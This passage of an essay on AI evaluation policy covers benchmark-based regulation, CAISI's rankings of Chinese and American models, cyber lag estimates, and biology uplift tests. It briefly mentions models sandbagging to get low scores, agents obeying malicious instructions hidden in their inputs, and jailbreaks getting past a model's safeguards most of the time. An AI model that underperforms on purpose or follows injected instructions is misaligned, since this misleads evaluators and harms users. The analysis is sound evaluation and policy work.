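| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Carrying out AI research | 0 |

The large question counts are less impressive than they look. Most of the questions counted as testing whether models make things up were ordinary factual questions from MMLU, and the researchers treated a wrong answer as an invention. The MMLU total of 115,700 also equals the size of the whole published dataset, which has about 100,000 training questions and only about 14,000 in the scored test.

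The zeros are more believable, because removing questions could not add new ones about evading oversight. But they apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, although coding skill is relevant to AI research. They also left out a set of biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) later described the zeros as covering "the entire public benchmark corpus", but the count does not support that.

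Prandi and colleagues' count is a stronger objection to using familiar benchmarks for the safety evaluations that follow classification than to using them for classification itself. A regulator can identify which models are among the most capable without questions on evading oversight, provided that general scores are a good guide to other abilities. But a developer who has to assess the risk of losing control of a model can't do that with MMLU, whatever the score.

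### Compute as a cruder measure

The best defence of benchmarks is that the current presumption relies on training compute, which is an even less direct measure of risk. Training compute measures what went into a model, much as years of schooling measure what went into a pupil. It doesn't reflect the quality of the training data, as Hobbhahn and colleagues point out, or the extra computing a model may do while answering a question.

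Two models from their example show the difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24,

or about a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on all four benchmarks. The compute rule would presume that only the weaker model had high-impact capabilities, while the benchmark score, with GPT-4o as the reference, would catch only the stronger one.

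Compute still has practical advantages over benchmarks. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas benchmarks require a finished or nearly finished model. Compute also does not saturate, and a model cannot lower it by answering badly. It is therefore a reasonable first filter, and benchmarks can help find models it misses, such as DeepSeek-V3. Article 51 allows this use, because a model below the compute threshold can still qualify on its capabilities.

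Letting a low benchmark score exempt a model that had passed the compute threshold would be riskier. Developers may try to use low scores to argue that a model is an exception. A low score could mean that training went badly and the model is weak, but it could also come from sandbagging or a fault like the one that put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the list. Before accepting the score, the Commission would need to run the tests itself and look for dangerous abilities that general benchmarks do not cover.

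## The US government's ranking of Chinese and American models

The European Commission may have to run benchmarks itself before it can trust a developer's score. The US government already does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first results in September 2025. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best models that US companies had released.

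V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to them. CAISI gave V4 nine benchmarks in five domains and compared it with American models, including these two:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
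| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
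| | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

In the cyber benchmark, a model must break into deliberately vulnerable programs. In PortBench, it rewrites a working program in another programming language, and in SWE-Bench Verified, it fixes bugs users have reported in real software. The mathematics problems come from contests for high-school students.

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are held-out benchmarks. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, while a few outside organisations may have seen the ARC puzzles. CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones V4 did well on.

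### How CAISI calculates ability

The overall scores come from item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between two numbers:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

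where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is greater by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is greater by 3, the chance is 95%.

Nobody can observe θ or δ, so CAISI estimates them from a record of which models solved which tasks. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that fit the record best. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. Binet did something similar by hand when he placed each task at the age when most children could do it. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI used 16 benchmarks to put 35 models on one scale.

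CAISI then stretches the scale so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, which multiplies its odds by

3^(460/200) = 12.5.

CAISI's later reports describe the scale as multiplying the odds by ten for every 400 points, which gives 14, so the ratio is roughly 13. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 13 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 13 times in 14, or about 93% of the time.

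The same ratio makes less difference on very easy or very hard tasks:

| V4's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

This is why a ratio of 13 can produce a moderate gap in percentages. Suppose V4 has a 10% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 90% chance of solving each task in the other half. It would score 50%, and GPT-5.5 would score 79%. Their actual scores on ARC-AGI-2 were 46% and 79%.

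Only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale. CAISI could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction, so V4's score of 800 and GPT-5.5's score of 1260 don't imply that V4 is 63% as capable.

### How a score becomes a lag

To convert ability into time, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It then picks out the models that scored higher than any earlier model from the same country, and fits a straight line to each country's record-setters. Brigham's table of nations compared countries by their averages, but this chart compares only their best models. The lag is the horizontal distance:

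lag = date V4 came out − date American models reached V4's score.

V4 came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The gap in ability can grow while the lag stays the same. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 199 points higher than V4, and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 460 points higher. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 back, V4 would still have matched GPT-5 and been about eight months behind. The lag therefore helps estimate when people will be able to download abilities that American companies now sell. The difference in points better measures how much stronger the best American model is today.

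Release decisions affect the lag too. A company that finishes a model in January and releases it in June will look five months slower than it was. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so a lag between public models may understate their lead in research.

Random error matters less. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month, so V4's margin of error of 28 points equals only about half a month of progress. But the margin is valid only if CAISI chose the right benchmarks and one number can describe a model's ability.

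### Does one ranking fit all nine benchmarks?

CAISI uses a version of item response theory that assumes tasks differ only in difficulty. Of two models, the one with higher ability should then have better odds of success on every task, by the same ratio each time. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

GPT-5.5's lead over V4 varied widely across the nine benchmarks. It was 39 points on the cyber benchmark, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, but no more than three on any mathematics contest. Some of this variation comes from saturation, since all the models in the table scored above 90% on the contests.

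Saturation doesn't explain why V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests and on FrontierScience. Opus's lead of 199 points should have made its odds of solving a problem roughly three times V4's. V4 scored 97% on OTIS-AIME, so we would expect about 99% from Opus, but it scored 92%. That contest has only 30 problems, and the other three reversals were of two percentage points or less, so chance may have played a part. But the previous Chinese model that CAISI tested, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, had a similar profile. In late 2025 CAISI found that it scored 93% on SMT 2025, slightly above GPT-5's 92%, but only 40% on Cybench, another hacking benchmark, where GPT-5 scored 74%.

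Contamination of the Chinese models' training data may explain this profile, or the models may be better at exam questions than at long, multi-step tasks. The two software benchmarks offer some support for contamination, since V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public one and 34 behind on the private one. But rewriting a program is a different task from fixing a fault, and V4 was furthest behind on the cyber benchmark, which is public, so contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better test would be to give both models newly written tasks like SWE-Bench's, as researchers did with GSM8K.

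V4's cyber result also deserves some caution, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 tasks on V4 and used item response theory to estimate how it would have done on the rest. This saves money, but the estimate assumes that one ability score predicts success on every task.

The weights also affect the result, as they did in the European proposal. CAISI weights its five domains equally. With those weights, GPT-5.5 leads V4 by an average of 20 percentage points on the nine benchmarks. If each benchmark counted equally, mathematics would make up a third of the total and the lead would be 14 points. CAISI does not calculate its overall score by averaging percentages, but its choice of domains affects that score in a similar way. Equal weights are a reasonable default for describing general ability, but a hospital or bank choosing a model should look at the domain it cares about.

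### Two months, four months or eight

DeepSeek's technical report made V4 look much closer to the frontier. CAISI calculated that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But Fortune (2026) quotes DeepSeek's report as saying that V4 trailed the best models "by approximately three to six months". *DeepSeek V4*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, called this an admission and said the real gap felt larger. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, called this estimate broadly consistent with others that put the United States about seven months ahead.

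Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is half of CAISI's figure, but it is an average over several months and compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones.

The smallest gap came from a different kind of test, Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. The Next Web (2026) reported this gap as an American lead that had "collapsed to 2.7%", citing Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

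The percentage is meaningless, because the zero on this scale is as arbitrary as the zero on CAISI's. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6% although no one had changed a vote. The difference of 39 points does mean something. On the usual version of the scale, the stronger model wins with odds of

10^(39/400) = 1.25 to 1,

or about 56% of the time. Voters found the two models' answers nearly equally good.

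Arena's result doesn't contradict CAISI's, because the two organisations tested different Chinese models, and a visitor who asks Arena for a recipe or a cover letter will seldom discover which model is better at breaking into a computer. The Next Web also compared the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on ordinary benchmarks in 2023, so an unknown part of the "collapse" comes from the change of measure. Arena's result is nearly useless to a government worried about cyberattacks, but it is probably more relevant than CAISI's to a company that wants a chatbot to answer customers' emails.

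### CAISI's reasons and some objections

CAISI took several steps to make the comparison fair to V4. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to check that it had installed the model properly. It gave all the models the same software for carrying out long tasks and the same limits on how much text they could process. Choosing the benchmarks in advance also addressed a possible problem with DeepSeek's report, since a developer can publish only the results it likes.

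Fixing the list in advance stops evaluators from choosing benchmarks because of this model's results, but by then CAISI already knew from earlier Chinese models where they tended to be weak. It could have picked those areas without seeing any result for V4. There is no evidence that it did, and almost anyone would count software and cybersecurity as important uses. One of CAISI's charts does give a selective impression, because it sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lagged. The chart leaves out the contests where V4 did about as well as GPT-5.5, so the full table is a fairer summary.

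Using the same setup for every model can also put some of them at a disadvantage. When CAISI tested another Chinese model in July, it used a mathematics prompt that the developer had recommended, and reported that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than GPT-5.5's lead over V4 on any of the three contests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs similar tests, acknowledged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not looked for ways to get the best performance from each one.

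Another objection concerns who makes the tests. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (2026), Deshmukh, a researcher at an Indian think tank, argues that American firms, universities and standards bodies largely decide what counts as a good model, and that other countries need "evaluation sovereignty", the ability to design and check their own tests. This matters a great deal for tests of fairness, since a benchmark written for Americans may miss caste prejudice. The objection is weaker for most of CAISI's nine benchmarks, because whether a program works after a model has rewritten it doesn't depend on the model's country of origin. But CAISI still made a judgment about what matters when it counted hacking and not, for example, the quality of a model's Hindi.

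CAISI's place in government is a more direct reason for suspicion. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and its instructions refer to "adversary AI systems". When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The capability scores do not support the second claim, because weakness alone does not make a model dangerous. Other results in the same evaluation were more relevant. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with.

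CAISI has also published findings less favorable to American companies. In 2025 it reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model nearest to it in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. The 2026 finding is some evidence that the results were not decided in advance, though it doesn't prove that CAISI's choice of benchmarks was neutral.

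### Later models and different tests

In June 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, then four months old.

CAISI used different benchmarks in its two assessments, so the drop in the measured overall lag from eight months to six between April and June may not mean that the gap is closing. The July assessment left out abstract reasoning, in which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known fault in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack. Judging whether the gap is closing would require the lags of both Chinese models on the same set of benchmarks. CAISI made one clear improvement. It calculated a separate score for cyber ability, which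 is more useful for decisions about cybersecurity than an average that includes mathematics contests.

Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the test. UK AISI gave V4 and GLM-5.2 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Test | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
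| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI, five domains | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | UK AISI, simulated attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four domains | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated attack | Almost 7 months |

Both models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Still, UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap on its tests had narrowed.

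The next model, Kimi K3, received contradictory headlines within a few days. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026, shortly before a new model from Alibaba. On 22 July the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" (Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Two days later the newspaper reported that Kimi K3 was far behind its American rivals in hacking (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

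The second article was about *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and Shen gives an average of 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of break-in, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

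The joint assessment tested only cyber ability, so it can't refute a claim that Kimi K3 was a few weeks behind in general. Its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 also rests on ExploitBench alone, a public benchmark about one piece of browser software, whereas other models' scores come from a wider range of tasks. UK AISI and CAISI therefore gave Kimi K3 a larger margin of error, but that margin can't account for a model being unusually good or bad at attacking browsers. The simulated attack gives the ranking some support because it is a different sort of task and puts Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the American leaders in the same order.

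For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on American models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. A criminal who pays for ordinary access gets the models with these filters on. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can remove its safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests anyway. The gap between American and Chinese models in usefulness to criminals is therefore probably smaller than the gap in capability, and the Chinese model may be more useful for some attacks.

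### What the decisions relied on

The US government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost three years before CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese model. The original controls therefore cannot have relied on CAISI's rankings. Officials may have used the rankings when they considered later controls, but the timing of a rule would not be enough to show this. The official reasons for the rule, or records of the discussions behind it, would be much better evidence.

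The ranking would help little with this decision in any case. Someone who supports the controls can take an eight-month lag as evidence that they work, and a two-month lag as evidence that they need tightening. An opponent can reply that eight months is too little to justify the cost, and that two months shows the controls have failed. The lag also reflects Chinese companies' talent, their data and what they learn from American models, so to measure the effect of the controls, we would have to estimate how far behind those companies would be if they could buy any chips they wanted.

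In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered a ban on DeepSeek technology in the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order came five months after the evaluation of V4, but it covers all DeepSeek technology and sets no cut score.

CAISI's results could have a more direct effect on what the government buys. NIST, which has begun to call the unit CAISSI, lists an agreement under which CAISI helps evaluate AI systems during federal procurement. If an agency bought or rejected a model because of such an evaluation, it would need evidence that the benchmarks matched its own work.

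The clearest use of a lag in a policy argument is in a report that the Republican chairmen of two House committees released on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they wrote that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

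The foreword supports this with two findings about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. An American developer that the foreword does not name reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

The NIST finding compares GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models, so it has little bearing on the lag. The best of those models could be two months or two years behind the American frontier.

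The comparison with Mythos Preview is more relevant. It matches a September post from Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so if the two models are equally good, the lag was about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting an unrestricted rival as dangerous, though this doesn't make its tests wrong.

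Independent measurements are less dramatic. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). UK AISI's finding that the cyber lag had narrowed during the past year would have supported the chairmen's claim better than the evidence they cited. The estimates run from about four to seven months, so the old assumption of six months may still be roughly right.

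The chairmen have a much stronger case if the important word is "safely". A six-month lag gives no protection if the American models of six months ago were already dangerous. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of what it could do. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The foreword describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, a model well behind the frontier was good enough to help. For defenders, a model's rank matters less than whether it can carry out a given attack and who can get hold of it.

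Most of the report does not depend on the lag. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation focused on where the models come from, their data and training, whether their developers copied from American models without permission, and how companies acquire them, none of which a capability benchmark measures. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and received classified briefings.

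*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. One is to build an American open-weight alternative. Benchmarks are relevant here because, according to the report, companies choose Chinese models partly for their near-frontier performance, so an alternative that scored much worse would attract few users. Another recommendation is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This proposal is based on the models' origin and the concern that they may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Someone who shares that concern would not treat a model's score, high or low, as evidence that it is safe to use. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. To address their concern, those evaluations would have to test for hidden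 behaviour and weak security as well as the ability to solve tasks.

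## Biology tests and company decisions on release

The congressional committees were worried about what Chinese models allow people to do. American developers have the same worry about their own models, and the largest of them have written policies that link safeguards to test results. These policies describe dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Developers call this level a capability threshold and test for it before release. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar ones.

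A capability threshold is usually a description rather than a score. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Developers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer tests instead and then have to decide which result corresponds to the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides these substitutes into two kinds. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is much harder, and a model that does well on it has probably crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require experiments with human participants.

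### The release of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. They included separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information, and stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters. It released Sonnet 4, a less capable model, with its ordinary safeguards. These are some of the results it considered:

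| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score compared with internet only | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
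| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

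The ratio of 2.53 is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Anthropic reported ±13 percentage points for both averages. If that is the spread between participants, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the margin of error of the average, the range is wider. Both ranges include the 2.8 threshold.

Anthropic also set an upper threshold, a ratio of 5 or a gain of 80 percentage points, at which the model would create significant additional risk. Because the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 75 points. The trial therefore could not have shown that a model was above the threshold, although it could help to show that a model was below it.

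Opus 4's result was on the acceptable side of 2.8. Under a strict cut score like Florida's, that would have been a pass, but Anthropic considered the result too close to 2.8 to rule out a dangerous level of help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards as precautionary and says the company might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

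But the scores don't fully explain the decision. Sonnet 4 also beat the experts' average on the virology test and scored between the two lines on both long tasks, yet Anthropic judged it below the threshold. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had also decided to use the stricter safeguards on its next most advanced one, even if it had not established that they were needed. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary and to start improving them early. The tests of Opus 4 therefore had to justify much less than if Anthropic had planned to use ordinary safeguards.

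### Thresholds in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on regular reports about overall risk.

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which is close to the 2025 threshold, if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a model Anthropic released in September, notes that the company already treats several models as having reached CB-1. The 2026 cards therefore concentrate on CB-2.

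Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company released its newest model in November under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos.

To test whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, Anthropic asked teams to spend 16 hours using it to work on difficult scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos, though such guesses are weaker evidence than a control group. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded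 that the model had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. This is a serious weakness, because without a fixed line a company can call each new increase too small to matter, even if the increases add up to a dangerous ability. A line such as 2.8 is partly arbitrary, but outsiders can check whether a company respects it. Companies can also change how they define a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the definition of its novel weapons threshold.

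### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions combine text and images and cover problems in laboratory work with viruses. In the hardest version, each question has several statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%.

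That seems low for experts, but the scoring rule probably explains much of it. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the expert gets the whole question right

0.75^5 = 24%

of the time, compared with 3% for someone who guesses.

AI models quickly passed the experts' average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already done so by the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, so the company considered the test saturated. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reported results on 350 held-out virology questions from SecureBio. Every model beat the human average, which was 40% on this set, and OpenAI's o3 did best. The two human averages differ so much that saying a model has "beaten the experts" means little without stating the version of the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found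 that even Meta's Code World Model, which was built for programming, roughly matched the experts.

According to the same report, VCT tests how well a model can help troubleshoot virology experiments in practice. A high score is evidence that a model can answer difficult troubleshooting questions. To conclude that the model would help a novice make a weapon, we also have to assume that it answers a novice's vaguer questions equally well, that the novice can tell good advice from bad, and that a lack of advice is what holds novices back. VCT cannot test any of these assumptions.

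Another written test gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols into open-ended ones and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. The models that had beaten the human average in virology all scored below the median scientist, who got 42%. But criterion evidence has to come from a laboratory, where researchers can see whether people with access to a high-scoring model get more done.

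### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks represented the steps of producing a virus and included measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping human cells alive.

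The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. They chose these models, which included Opus 4, partly for their VCT scores. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
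|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.60 |
| Success at a typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the first ratio is very imprecise. The AI's effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

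The other results suggest that AI gave some help. The group with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group reached the step in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The estimate of 1.42 combines all five tasks, which makes better use of the data, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. These models probably helped novices a little, but are unlikely to have tripled their chance of success at a typical task.

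A model can score high on the VCT and still have a small effect for several reasons. Experts wrote the VCT questions and included the relevant details, while novices had to work out what to ask, a problem that users of medical chatbots also had. Models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong answers in a task that required choosing the right materials. In that task, the group with AI submitted its first requests sooner but was no more likely to ask for the correct materials. Some of the work also depended on seeing and handling things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine.

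An improvement in one step of a long process is also hard to detect in the number of people who finish. Suppose novices must complete three tasks in a row, and their chances of completing each are 55%, 30% and 40%. Then 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 6.6% of them will finish. If AI raises the first chance to 69% and leaves the others unchanged, 8.3% will finish. In a group of 76, that is about six people instead of five, a difference too small for any trial of this size to detect.

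The trial is more reassuring about AI than about novices in general. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project, so the results don't show that novices could do the whole process alone.

Studies of work on computers have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight biology benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices did not get the most out of them. Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview in spring 2026 also involved plans rather than laboratory work. According to *CB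 Threat Models*, another summary of that model's system card, no participant produced a plan that graders judged both credible in practice and greatly improved by the model.

The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and the best current ones are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case, even for 2025. We would learn much more from repeating the trial with a 2026 model, and with enough participants to allow for a lower success rate, than from another written test.

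### What a low score can support

A test like the Virology Capabilities Test is more useful for showing that a model is safe than for showing that it is dangerous. Almost any model that could guide someone through laboratory work should do well on it, but so would many models that could not give that guidance. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators got the model to do its best.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. When evaluators draw out a model's full ability, 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones score above the line. When they do this poorly, the figures fall to 50% and 20%.

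| How well the evaluators draw out ability | Chance that the model is dangerous after a low score | After a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 2% | 37% |
| Poorly | 14% | 38% |

Poor testing makes a low score much less reassuring but hardly changes what a high score means. Even a model with a high score is more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous may be enough to justify precautions, but the company would be wrong to announce that the model can help people make weapons.

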